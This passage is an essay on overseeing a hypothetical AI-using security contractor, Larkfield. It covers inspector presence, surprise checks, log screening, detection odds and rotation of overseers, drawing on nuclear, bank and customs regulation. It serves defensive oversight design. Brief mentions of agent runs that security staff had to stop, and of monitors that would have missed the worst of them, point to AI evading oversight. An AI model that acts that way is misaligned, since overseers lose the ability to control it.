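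Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and there are too few good evaluators for that.

Redactions do less damage when readers can see them. OpenAI limited direct quotations from its models' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report had contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each omission. METR stated that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, but readers have to take that on trust.

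Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with redactions that protect secrets but should not be used to hide a finding merely because it is embarrassing. They also discuss exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. An exit clause may persuade a nervous developer to try an assessment, but readers would mostly see assessments that went well.

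Detailed public reports on Larkfield could help criminals attack its clients, so the overseer should instead report fully to the inspectorate and the developer. The inspectorate could publish combined yearly figures for all its contractors, such as the number of jobs checked, access requests refused and faults still unrepaired after 90 days.

### Observing, demanding an answer and halting work

Observation is the easiest power for a host to grant, and it can achieve a lot when the host wants to improve. For example, Anthropic fixed one of the faults from the March exercise within 24 hours of METR's finding it. The terms Anthropic announced in October add a right to publish, but they do not mention a power to stop anything. Without that power, a founder who had ordered misuse would continue it while the overseer wrote a report.

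A power to demand answers makes evasion riskier. Larkfield's overseer could send a named person a written question, and that person would have two working days to reply. The developer could use a false answer to prove a breach of contract, which is hard to do with a vague remark in a corridor. An unanswered question would go straight to the inspectorate. Because an overzealous overseer could overwhelm a firm of 40 people with questions, the contract might allow no more than ten to be open at once, except after an accident.

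The power to halt work is the most intrusive, and American meat inspectors have a strong version of it. A plant may not slaughter animals for human food or dress the carcasses unless a federal inspector is continuously present. Inspectors examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards, and they can condemn a carcass, put a dirty machine out of use, or slow or stop the production line. They must tell the plant at once why they have acted, and the plant can appeal. In more serious cases the inspection service can withdraw its inspectors, which closes the slaughter line.

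A manager gains nothing by keeping the inspector out, because under the rule the line stops too. The rule also makes the plant depend on the inspection service. When budget cuts in 2013 threatened to send inspectors home without pay, plants across the country faced closure, and Congress moved money to keep the inspectors at work. An inspectorate that copied the rule would need a deputy for every overseer, because otherwise one overseer's illness could close Larkfield.

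Meat inspection is a poor model for most AI work. A slaughterhouse repeats the same steps all day, and its inspectors know what a diseased carcass looks like. Larkfield runs about 950 sessions each working day, and an improper one may look like a proper one. An overseer required to attend every session would approve them without looking, and Larkfield's staff could later say the overseer had allowed everything. The overseer might then be reluctant to report misuse they had failed to stop.

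The model suits a few especially dangerous jobs better. In American plants that only process meat, an inspector generally has to visit at least once a shift but need not stay throughout. Suppose three of Larkfield's 30 jobs a month involve hospital equipment whose failure could hurt patients. The developer could similarly refuse to start sessions on those jobs until the overseer or a deputy had logged in, and let the other 27 go ahead without either.

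For everything else, the overseer should be able to pause one job for up to 24 hours, or the whole firm if there are signs of an attack on a third party. They would call the developer's duty desk, which would cut off access. The developer would have to decide within the 24 hours whether to extend the pause, and the founder could not end it early. In July, AISI's security staff stopped every run within about an hour, and an overseer who had to wait for a Monday meeting could not act nearly that fast.

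A sudden stop can also do harm. If the model has switched off part of a hospital's network to test it, someone has to switch it back on. Before each job, Larkfield and the client should agree on a procedure for stopping safely, and staff should remain free to follow it during a pause. Mistaken pauses will cost money, and an overseer who fears blame for them won't use the power to pause work. The inspectorate should review each pause but punish only those made in bad faith or with obvious carelessness.

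If Larkfield held the model's weights, the developer could not cut off its access. The developer could supply software that stops working each day unless the overseer renews a code, which would be close to the slaughterhouse rule. But the founder controls the machines and might find an engineer to remove the lock. The overseer's power to halt work would therefore depend partly on the founder's obedience, so the developer should not rely on that power when deciding whether to hand over the weights.

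### A small contractor with records in several places

An evaluator at Anthropic can find most of the relevant records inside one company, but Larkfield's records are scattered, and its clients hold some of the most useful ones.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of model sessions | The developer | What staff asked the model to do and what it tried |
| Attack-tool logs and permission letters | Larkfield | Which machines the tools contacted and which clients had agreed |
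| Gateway log | The outside firm that runs the gateway | Which connections went through and which were blocked |
| Network logs | The bank or hospital | What reached its systems, and when |

Scattered records slow the overseer's work, but they are also harder to falsify. Suppose a hospital's log shows 300 connections from Larkfield on a Sunday, but the developer has no transcripts from that day. Someone may have used a different model or an ordinary hacking tool, or one of the clocks may be wrong. The founder could alter Larkfield's own log to hide the connections, but the hospital's log, which the founder could not alter, would still show them.

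The hospital has no duty to help the overseer, and its logs may contain private information. Larkfield's standard permission letter should therefore include a request for the times and addresses of connections during the test and for a month afterwards, which is usually all the overseer needs. The overseer should ask each client directly, because a founder who relays the request can discourage the client from agreeing. Some clients will still refuse, and the overseer should note which jobs they could not fully check.

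A firm like Irregular works for the developer itself, which holds the transcripts and may not want an outsider to find that it overlooked something in them. An overseer at such a firm would be in much the same position as the investigators at OpenAI, who had to ask for data and hope to get it. The inspectorate should therefore have its own agreement with the developer, which would set a deadline of perhaps two days for supplying transcripts and require the developer to explain any that are missing.

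A small office also makes it hard to keep conversations confidential. According to Reuters, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. But in a firm of 40 people, everyone will notice who spends half an hour with the overseer, and the founder may draw conclusions.

The overseer can make these conversations routine by meeting every member of staff twice a year, where the founder cannot overhear. At half an hour each, a full round takes 20 hours. The founder would know that everyone had talked to the overseer, but not who had mentioned the hospital.

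## Permanent presence, planned visits and surprise checks

An overseer with all these rights might work at Larkfield every day, spend one announced week there each quarter, or turn up without warning a few times a year. Permanent presence costs the most and gives the founder the most time to befriend the overseer, so it is justified only if the overseer finds things that visits would miss. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of AI developers, with extra investigations after serious incidents, because the systems change quickly, and they regard periodic reviews as a stopgap. But they are writing about developers that have invited evaluators in, and the same schedule may not work against a dishonest host.

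| Schedule | What a dishonest leader could still do | What it is good at finding |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent overseer | Misuse the model at night or from home; win the overseer over | Gradual changes, staff worries, decisions nobody wrote down |
| Announced visit | Tidy up beforehand and stop until the visitor leaves | Faults that need a specialist or a prepared test |
| Surprise visit | Finish quickly and hope nobody comes | How the team works on an ordinary day |
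| Visit after an incident | Keep the incident quiet | The causes of a known failure |
| Checks of logs held elsewhere | Misuse the model rarely, or make the misuse look like a client's job | Repeated misuse at any hour |

Even permanent presence leaves large gaps, because a full-time overseer works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Larkfield's founder can start a session outside those hours, such as on a Sunday night.

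### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, a minimum it reaffirmed in March (NRC, 2026). They check equipment, procedures and records, and specialists from regional offices join them for larger inspections. The inspectors cannot look at everything, because a plant's staff typically write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention.

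The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires a nuclear plant to give its resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, and to make sure that nobody announces an inspector's arrival. According to an NRC blog post reprinted by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2017), the agency has cited plants whose workers tipped off colleagues that inspectors were on site. Resident inspectors can therefore make surprise checks even though everyone knows they work there. Everyone in Larkfield's 40-person office will see the overseer come in, so the overseer's choice of job or file has to be the surprise.

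The number of resident inspectors is a poor guide to how much inspecting they do. The NRC is keeping two per plant while cutting routine inspection hours by an estimated 38 percent. Visits from the regional offices will become smaller and less frequent, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews are enough. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) adds that since 2025 the agency has guided inspectors to check the minimum number of items each procedure allows, instead of a number in the middle of the range. The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to 25 years of improving performance, which is a reasonable argument, although the agency also once thought well of Davis-Besse's performance.

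### What the residents missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of 69 tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when the nozzle tipped over. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a pineapple-sized hole beside it, through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel liner about three-sixteenths of an inch thick still held back the pressurised water, and it was not designed to do so. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 2004 that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. By the NRC's preliminary estimate, the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The shutdown cost the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, about $640 million.

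The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant the whole time, and they knew about most of the symptoms. Unexplained leakage of cooling water had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. After FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve, the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25, several times the old level but well below the legal limit of 1. Air coolers that had seldom needed cleaning needed it 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. In its 1999 inspection reports, the NRC called all this a "distraction to plant personnel".

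A FirstEnergy official said that during a refuelling shutdown in 2000 he showed one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the reactor lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but said he would not have thought them significant. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the senior resident inspector knew about deposits on the lid but did not follow them up or tell his supervisor. He had inspected the plant's response to an earlier case of acid corrosion, had thought well of it, and expected FirstEnergy to deal with the lid too. Company documents later indicated that staff had cleaned the lid, although large deposits remained.

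None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had received training in this kind of corrosion. For about a year from November 1998, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. In 1999 it got 1,422 hours of inspection, while the average single-reactor plant in the region got 2,558. The regional office was busy with three troubled plants and considered Davis-Besse a good performer.

Both inquiries had the benefit of hindsight, and the signs that now look obvious were among thousands of other reports. The residents saw the evidence every week, but they had an explanation for it and did not know enough to doubt that explanation. Neither inquiry blamed the failure mainly on friendship or favours. Larkfield's overseer could likewise accept a wrong explanation for an alert that goes off every Tuesday.

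A check requested by outsiders led to the discovery. After engineers found serious cracks in nozzles at a South Carolina plant in 2001, the NRC asked similar plants to examine theirs. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the following spring, and the NRC settled for February. Within weeks, the examination revealed the problem that people had missed during years of daily presence at the plant. An inspectorate overseeing several AI contractors could similarly send a specialist to each one with a list of faults found at the others. For example, the open internet connection at Irregular would have justified testing every contractor's connection that same week.

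### Examiners at the largest banks

The largest American banks have far bigger teams of overseers. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest banking groups. Those teams may have changed in size since, and they are small compared with the banks, some of which employ more than 100,000 people. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, permanently stations examiners in big banks' offices.

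An examiner can be dedicated to one bank without working on its premises, and British regulators mostly work this way. Examiners spend much of their time reading the bank's daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They also meet managers regularly and carry out a few detailed examinations a year. Bank records can be read from anywhere, whereas a nuclear inspector has to inspect equipment such as pumps in person.

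The same is true of Larkfield's transcripts, which the developer holds. The overseer could spend three days a week at Larkfield and two at the inspectorate, where the founder cannot see which sessions they are reading. The overseer would also have lunch with the founder less often.

### When supervisors disappear, or pay more attention

The best evidence that supervision restrains a business comes from a lapse in supervision that office politics caused by accident. In 1983 the body that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five southern states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Thrifts took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. Of the 48 staff in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they had almost 500 thrifts to cover between them. Supervision did not return to normal for more than two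 years.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in these states with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Both groups were subject to the same rules. With controls for local conditions, the thrifts that had lost their supervisors increased risky property investments by about 3.5 percentage points of their assets on average, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster and used accounting tricks to look better capitalised. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the lapse caused 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

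The main rival explanation is the oil boom and bust, which hit Texas and Louisiana hard. But thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Ordinary commercial banks in the same five states, which had other supervisors, showed no such change, so it is hard to blame the local economy.

In early 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign. The thrifts stopped taking extra risks when the visitors arrived, even though the visitors knew nothing about the individual thrifts. This supports using visiting examiners who don't know the firms, but Kandrac and Schlusche think it plausible that people who knew the thrifts would have achieved more.

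A moderate increase in supervision also seems to help. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the fact that each Federal Reserve district gives its largest banks extra attention, so the fourth-largest bank in one district may get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks ninth in another. They wrote in Liberty Street Economics (2016) that a top-five bank gets 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than a similar bank outside the top five in its district.

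The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns, but they grew as fast and earned as much. This evidence is weaker than the thrift evidence because nobody withdrew or added supervisors. A bank that dominates its district may differ from its match in ways that size and loan records do not capture. Slides from the New York Fed show that the hours data start in 2006, while the comparison of banks goes back to 1991. For the earlier years, the researchers had to assume that a bank's rank attracted supervisors' attention in the same way. All five economists behind these two banking studies worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in showing that supervision works.

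### Roads, factories and power plants

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. It reports that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Engineers measured missing spending by independently estimating what each road should have cost and comparing this with the village's accounts. Officials told the villages about the audits in advance. Inviting more villagers to monitor the project had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because a worker notices an unpaid wage more easily than a thin layer of gravel.

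Extra inspections achieved much less in Gujarat. In a separate experiment from the one on auditors' pay, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to roughly double inspections of a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

The random visits went mostly to plants where there was little to find. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on their model of how the regulator chose, but it is plausible that the chosen inspections cut pollution more,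 because inspectors hear complaints, see smoke and remember last year's readings.

Letting inspectors choose whom to visit also makes it easy for a captured inspector to help a friend by never visiting. Larkfield's overseer should choose most of the checks but draw some by lot, so that a favoured client or engineer cannot escape them all.

China's central government sent inspectors to the provinces for about a month at a time. Karplus and Wu (2023), in *Dynamic responses of SO2 pollution to China's environmental inspections*, found that sulphur dioxide pollution from coal power plants fell while the inspectors were there and rebounded after they left. A plant can run its pollution controls for a month and then save money by turning them down. Larkfield's founder could likewise behave well only during announced visits.

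### Why the results differ

The size of the change explains some of the difference. The thrifts went from normal supervision to almost none, and the Indonesian villages went from almost no audits to guaranteed audits. In Gujarat, inspectors were already visiting the worst polluters often before the extra inspections were added. If a developer has nobody watching a contractor, the first overseer it adds will probably make more difference than the second.

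Whether to announce a check also depends on whether the evidence lasts. A village head who expects an audit cannot replace gravel missing from a road without paying for it, so advance warning encourages honesty. Smoke disperses, so a plant that cleans up for a visit leaves little trace of last month's pollution. At Larkfield, transcripts remain on the developer's servers, while a conversation in which the founder tells staff to keep quiet may leave little trace. The inspectorate can therefore announce that it will check the stored records of every job, but it should keep the dates of its visits secret.

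What follows an inspection probably matters just as much. Thrift supervisors could go to a thrift's board and demand changes, and enforcement actions rose by 76 percent after the 1986 campaign. Gujarat's regulator mainly penalized extreme polluters, so moderate polluters had less to fear from a second visit. The Chinese inspectors left after a month and the visiting thrift supervisors after six weeks, but Dallas was hiring permanent supervisors by the time its visitors left.

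These studies are good evidence about deterrence because they show how organisations respond to being watched. They are weaker evidence on whether an overseer would catch a founder who is trying not to be caught. Many of the thrifts' risky loans were legal, much of the factories' pollution was released openly from chimneys, and none of the studies involved someone secretly misusing a tool that leaves a transcript. Some arithmetic is more useful for judging whether an overseer would catch that founder.

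### The odds of finding ten bad sessions

Suppose the overseer reads a random fraction *f* of Larkfield's sessions each month and recognises a bad one, on reading it, with probability *s*. Each bad session then has probability *fs* of exposing the founder. If there are *k* bad sessions, and detecting one does not affect the chance of detecting the others, the overseer misses them all with probability (1 − *fs*)^*k* and finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *fs*)^*k*.

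Larkfield runs about 20,000 sessions a month. If the overseer reads 400, *f* is 0.02, and *s* might be 0.8. With ten bad sessions, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.984^10, or about 15 percent.

| Bad sessions in the month | Sessions read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 15% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 6,500 | 95% |
| 200 | 400 | 96% |

At ten minutes a session, reading 400 sessions takes about 67 hours, a large part of an overseer's month. Reading 6,500 would keep nearly seven people busy full time. Random reading is good at catching repeated misuse but bad at catching a single offence. A sample of 400 will almost certainly expose a founder who diverts one session in a hundred, or 200 a month.

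Even these odds are probably too high, because the overseer may not be able to tell a crime from an authorised attack. If the overseer recognises only one bad session in ten, reading 400 gives a 2 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. The formula also treats each bad session as an independent chance of detection. If one forged permission letter covers all ten, an overseer who believes it in one session will believe it in the others, so reading more sessions cannot raise the chance of detection above the chance of spotting the forgery.

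Checking jobs is more efficient than reading sessions. Suppose all ten sessions belong to one sham job among the month's 30. If the overseer checks six jobs at random and recognizes a sham four times in five, the chance of catching it is 20 percent of 80 percent, or 16 percent. Reading 400 sessions gives about the same chance. At two hours a job, checking six jobs takes 12 hours. Checking all 30 takes 60 hours and raises the chance to 80 percent.

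The developer's employee already phones every client before a job starts, so the overseer should look for evidence that a client could not fake on a call. This might include an office, several years of accounts, and a security manager whose number the overseer found independently. These checks would not catch bad sessions hidden inside genuine jobs, but the gateway should block any that go to an unapproved address.

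### The odds of walking in at the right time

If surprise visits come at random, averaging one a month, the chance of at least one visit within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*), where e is about 2.718. For a scheme that lasts two weeks, or about half a month, the chance of a visit during the scheme is 39 percent. For one that lasts two days, it is about 6 percent. If visits averaged one a week, the chance for the two-week scheme would be about 86 percent.

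Those are the odds that a visitor is in the building during the scheme, and the visitor may still notice nothing. If each visit during the scheme has an even chance of exposing it, the 39 percent chance of a visit becomes about a 22 percent chance of detection. An announced visit might have no chance of exposing the scheme, because the founder can wait for the visit to end.

The timing of surprise visits has to be random. If an inspectorate makes exactly one surprise visit each calendar month and comes on the 3rd, the founder knows there won't be another until the next month. The inspectorate can avoid this by drawing a random number every working morning, with a one-in-21 chance of sending an inspector that day. About a third of months would then pass without a visit and some would have three, which would make the inspectors' time harder to plan.

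A 39 percent chance of losing access to the model may be enough to deter a founder who is thinking about money. Suppose losing access would cost the founder $5 million. The expected loss is then nearly $2 million, so selling a hospital's weaknesses for $500,000 would be a bad bet. Selling them for $3 million would be a good one, and a founder facing bankruptcy may not care about the odds. The calculation also fails if the founder doubts that the developer would cut off such a good customer.

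### What automated screening adds

A program that scans every session can flag suspicious ones for the overseer to read. Suppose it flags half of the bad sessions and 1 percent of Larkfield's legitimate ones, about 200 a month. The overseer reads every flagged session and, as before, recognises a bad one 80 percent of the time. Each of the ten bad sessions then has a 40 percent chance of exposing the founder, and the chance that at least one does is above 99 percent. The overseer reads about 205 sessions, half as many as in the random sample.

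A much worse program would still help. If the founder disguises the misuse so well that the program flags only 5 percent of bad sessions, the chance of catching at least one is about a third, twice the chance from reading 400 sessions at random. But the warning about the forged letter applies even more strongly here, because a program tends to make the same mistake every time. For instance, some of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the worst of the Irregular runs.

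Some of the most useful screening does not require interpreting transcripts. A simple program can list sessions without a job number, sessions that ran after a job had ended, and connections in the gateway log that match no transcript. It can run while the overseer is asleep. The developer or the inspectorate should run it, because a founder who did so could switch it off or learn what it does not check.

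If the overseer asks only about flagged sessions, a patient founder could still work out from the questions what triggers a flag. The overseer should therefore ask about some innocent sessions too, and keep reading perhaps 100 sessions a month at random in case the program is missing a whole category of misuse. The inspectorate could also plant a few invented bad sessions in the stored transcripts each month. Measuring the share that the program flags, and the share of those that the overseer recognises, would replace the guesses of 50 and 80 percent.

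### Matching the schedule to the danger

Announced visits work well against carelessness, because people who have made an honest mistake have no reason to hide it. They may find and fix it while preparing. The 20 specialist days already in Larkfield's budget would cover four five-day visits a year, during which the specialist could test the gateway and look for faults that had turned up at other contractors. The next visit should be brought forward after a serious incident anywhere. Between visits, live monitoring can stop an agent in minutes, which is faster than scheduled human checks can manage.

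Misuse by staff calls mainly for automated screening of the developer's transcripts and the gateway's log, which staff cannot alter. An engineer who attacks a former employer may do it once, late at night, and a surprise visit would seldom coincide with it. The firm's founder will usually want to help, so the overseer can share most of the results with the firm, but not the rules the screening program uses.

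Larkfield needs nearly every kind of oversight to guard against the founder. The overseer should check every client, read what the program flags, and be around often enough for staff to mention something odd. A second inspector should arrive unannounced about once a month, using about half of the 25 days a year set aside for back-checks. The overseer shouldn't know about these visits in advance either, because a captured overseer could warn the founder. The second inspector might pick a job and ask to see everything about it before lunch.

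A contractor that cannot justify a permanent overseer could still have log screening and surprise visits, at a fraction of the cost. If a contractor holds the model's weights, however, the developer has no transcripts to screen. Someone from the inspectorate should be present whenever the model runs, in shifts if necessary, and the machines should be off when no inspector is there.

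## Rotating overseers and team leaders

An overseer who spends most of the week at Larkfield will get to know its founder well. After a few years, they may find it hard to write a report that could close the firm. Many inspectorates therefore reassign inspectors after a set time. "Rotation" can mean three practices, each of which interrupts a different kind of capture.

| Practice | What it interrupts | What it does not touch |
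|---|---|---|
| Moving overseers between teams | Friendship with the leader, and favours that both sides expect to repeat | A single large bribe; an inspectorate that is lenient everywhere |
| Moving team leaders | The leader's hold over staff, records and the overseer | Bad habits the whole team shares; an owner whom nobody can move |
| Alternating between two inspectorates | Leniency that comes from one inspectorate's funding or culture | Opinions that everyone in the field shares |

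Larkfield's founder has more reason to befriend an overseer who will stay for ten years than one who will leave in two. But if the inspectorate itself is afraid of upsetting Larkfield's developer, rotating its overseers will not help.

### Officials and censors in imperial China

Chinese emperors used versions of these measures for centuries. Under the rule of avoidance, an official could not govern the place he came from. In the Qing dynasty (1644–1912), a county magistrate could not serve in his home province, or within 500 *li* (nearly 300 kilometres) of his home, even across a provincial border. Postings nominally lasted about three years, but many magistrates moved sooner. The aim was to keep an official's relatives from profiting from his office and to stop him from building a local following.

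Rotation could leave a magistrate without local knowledge. He might not understand the dialect, and he relied on local clerks who kept the tax and court records. The law limited clerks to five years, but many stayed on by changing their names. Magistrates therefore depended on people they were supposed to control. To reduce this dependence, they hired private secretaries from elsewhere, who knew law or accounting and worked only for them. An overseer who brings a specialist from the inspectorate has the same protection.

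A separate body, the Censorate, investigated officials and reported to the emperor. In the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) it sent inspectors to the provinces for about a year at a time. They were junior in rank but could impeach a governor. But they depended on the emperor, who sometimes had critics beaten or killed, and court factions used impeachment against their rivals. Corruption remained common throughout, and nobody can say how much worse it would have been without these rules.

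### Present limits

Modern inspectorates mostly allow longer postings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, requires the examiner in charge of a large bank to move to another bank every five years. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC judged its risk of regulatory capture only by the tone of its media coverage and how much its examiners rotated among banks. The OCC did not consider how many of its staff came from the industry or left for it.

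The rotation rule also had gaps. Team leads, who work under the examiner in charge, had to change positions only every ten years, and GAO learned that a new position at the same bank counted. A team lead could therefore supervise a bank's lending for ten years and its asset management for another ten. The deputy comptrollers, who each oversaw several large banks, had no limit, though they had served about three and a half years on average. The OCC has since carried out seven of GAO's nine recommendations, none of which concerned the length of postings. OCC (2025) then announced a reorganisation of its supervision, so some of these posts may have changed.

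Another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), rotates the examiners in charge of large banks but not necessarily the managers who can change their findings. In 2024 GAO reported that the FDIC set no time limit for "case managers", who coordinate the supervision of a bank from a regional office. Examiners at two banks described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with the banks that may have been improper. The FDIC objected that GAO had relied on interviews, and that case managers were a safeguard against captured examiners. In June, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still urged the FDIC to adopt a limit. An AI inspectorate should rotate the people who edit its overseers' reports as well as the overseers, because an editor who has dealt with the same founder for ten years can soften a report without visiting the firm.

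The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to raise the limit on resident inspectors' time at one site from seven years to ten to help with recruitment (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025), one of the commissioners, wrote that having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. The NRC (2026) made the same change for inspectors at nuclear fuel plants. These inspectors must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, to keep them objective, and the NRC normally gives a newcomer about three months alongside the departing inspector.

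The recruitment problem may be milder for AI overseers. A nuclear inspector's family usually has to move house with each posting, while an overseer in San Francisco or London might only have to change their commute. The problem would be just as bad for an inspectorate whose contractors are in different countries.

US rules allow the partner who leads a listed company's audit to serve for five years, then bar that partner from the same client for another five. The partner who reviews the audit has the same limit. Very small audit firms are exempt if the audit regulator reviews the work at least every three years, which is sensible for a firm that has nobody to rotate in. The European Union also makes listed companies change their audit firm, generally after ten years, although member states can allow extensions.

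These limits range from five to ten years, and the NRC's experience suggests that convenience strongly influences the choice. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption in the customs*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, reports that Italy's customs service sets shorter postings for riskier jobs. An AI inspectorate could likewise set the shortest postings at contractors whose leaders could do the most harm.

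### Bribery in the laboratory

The best-known test of rotation is a game in Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999), which paired students in Bonn for 30 rounds, with one acting as a firm and the other as a public official. A journal published the final version of the paper in 2004.

In each round the firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the game's currency, and an official who accepted received three times the offer. The official then chose between two options. The honest one gave the firm and the official 36 talers each. The crooked one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, but cost each of the 16 other players 3 talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned and drop out of the game. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned bribery.

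When the same pairs played together throughout, firms offered an average of 2.93 talers per round, and officials made the crooked choice in 43.3 percent of rounds. When the computer formed new pairs each round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers, and officials made the crooked choice in 14.3 percent of rounds. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour. Firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round, as they could in fixed pairs.

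The fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same game, so Abbink did not assign students to the two versions at random. The rotation was also extreme, as if Larkfield had a new overseer for every job. In addition, the newcomers had nothing to learn. Even with this much rotation, officials made the crooked choice in one round out of seven, which suggests that some people will trade favours with a stranger.

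Later experiments had broadly similar results for officials, but not always for the people bribing them. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of bad decisions, but that just as many firms offered bribes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often to strangers. According to U4, rotation discouraged the Chinese bribers less than the German ones. An inspectorate should therefore expect founders to keep trying to bribe each new overseer.

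Field evidence is scarce. U4 cites a 2017 review that found no qualitative or quantitative field studies of whether staff rotation reduces corruption. Moldova's customs service rotated 80 percent of the staff at one office in 2002 and reported that the office then collected more revenue in a week than in the whole previous month. But the service was judging its own reform, and staff may have behaved better only because their managers were paying attention.

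### Who controls the draw

Somebody has to decide who rotates where, and a corrupt insider can influence that decision. U4 describes an official in Mexico's customs service who sold a secret rotation schedule to organised criminals, so they knew which officers would be on duty.

The best study of this problem comes from Madagascar's main port, where official rules required customs to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) compared the actual assignments with what random assignment would produce, looking for inspectors and brokers who were paired more often than expected (VoxDev, *Corruption in Customs*). Declarations from these pairs carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent.

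The customs service then let an outside party assign the inspectors. This helped confirm that the researchers had detected real manipulation, but insiders found a new way to manipulate the process, and the corruption returned. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost about 3 percent of all taxes collected and that a few inspectors and brokers caused most of the loss. Fernandes, Raballand and Chalendard add that staff who carry out such reforms need political support and protection from retaliation.

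An AI inspectorate has an easier task because it makes only a few assignments a year. It could number the candidates, give the list to the contractor and the developer, and use the next day's public lottery result to choose one. Nobody at the inspectorate could then steer the draw, although its director would still decide who was on the list.

The Madagascar method also works on the second inspectors who visit Larkfield unannounced each month. If six people are equally likely to make each visit, each should make about two of the year's twelve visits. The chance that a fair draw would give someone in the group seven visits is below 1 percent, so if that happens, somebody should examine how the inspectorate ran the draws. The same test would not work for the main postings, because there are only one or two new overseers a year.

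### What a newcomer finds

Audits are a better guide than bribery games to the effects of rotating overseers who are honest but comfortable. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used confidential Chinese data on how often auditors made companies correct their accounts before publishing them. Corrections became more common in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The successor's fresh view of the accounts cannot explain the increase in the departing partner's last year. Departing partners probably knew that someone else would soon read their files and did not want to leave mistakes in them.

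Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) used American companies' correspondence with the stock market regulator to identify changes of audit partner. They found no change in how often accounts contained errors after a new partner arrived. But companies discovered and announced more errors in their earlier accounts, which suggests that new partners exposed old mistakes without preventing new ones. Companies also valued some assets more cautiously.

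The two studies measured different things in different countries, so they do not really contradict each other. In both, the benefit came around the handover. Auditors have clients who pay them and firms that want to keep those clients, so the results may not carry over to an overseer on a fixed salary. Copying the useful part would still take little work. A new overseer at Larkfield should reopen 20 of the predecessor's closed checks, chosen at random, within the first three months. Every overseer should know from the start that a successor will do this.

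### Two inspectorates taking turns

Replacing an overseer does not help if everyone in the inspectorate is lenient. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, which makes it possible to compare how lenient the two are. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. State supervisors then partly offset this by upgrading banks more often.

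The banks could not choose which supervisor's turn it was, so they are probably not the reason for the difference. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. The researchers suspected that state supervisors were more lenient because they worried about the local economy and had fewer resources, but found little sign that these supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks.

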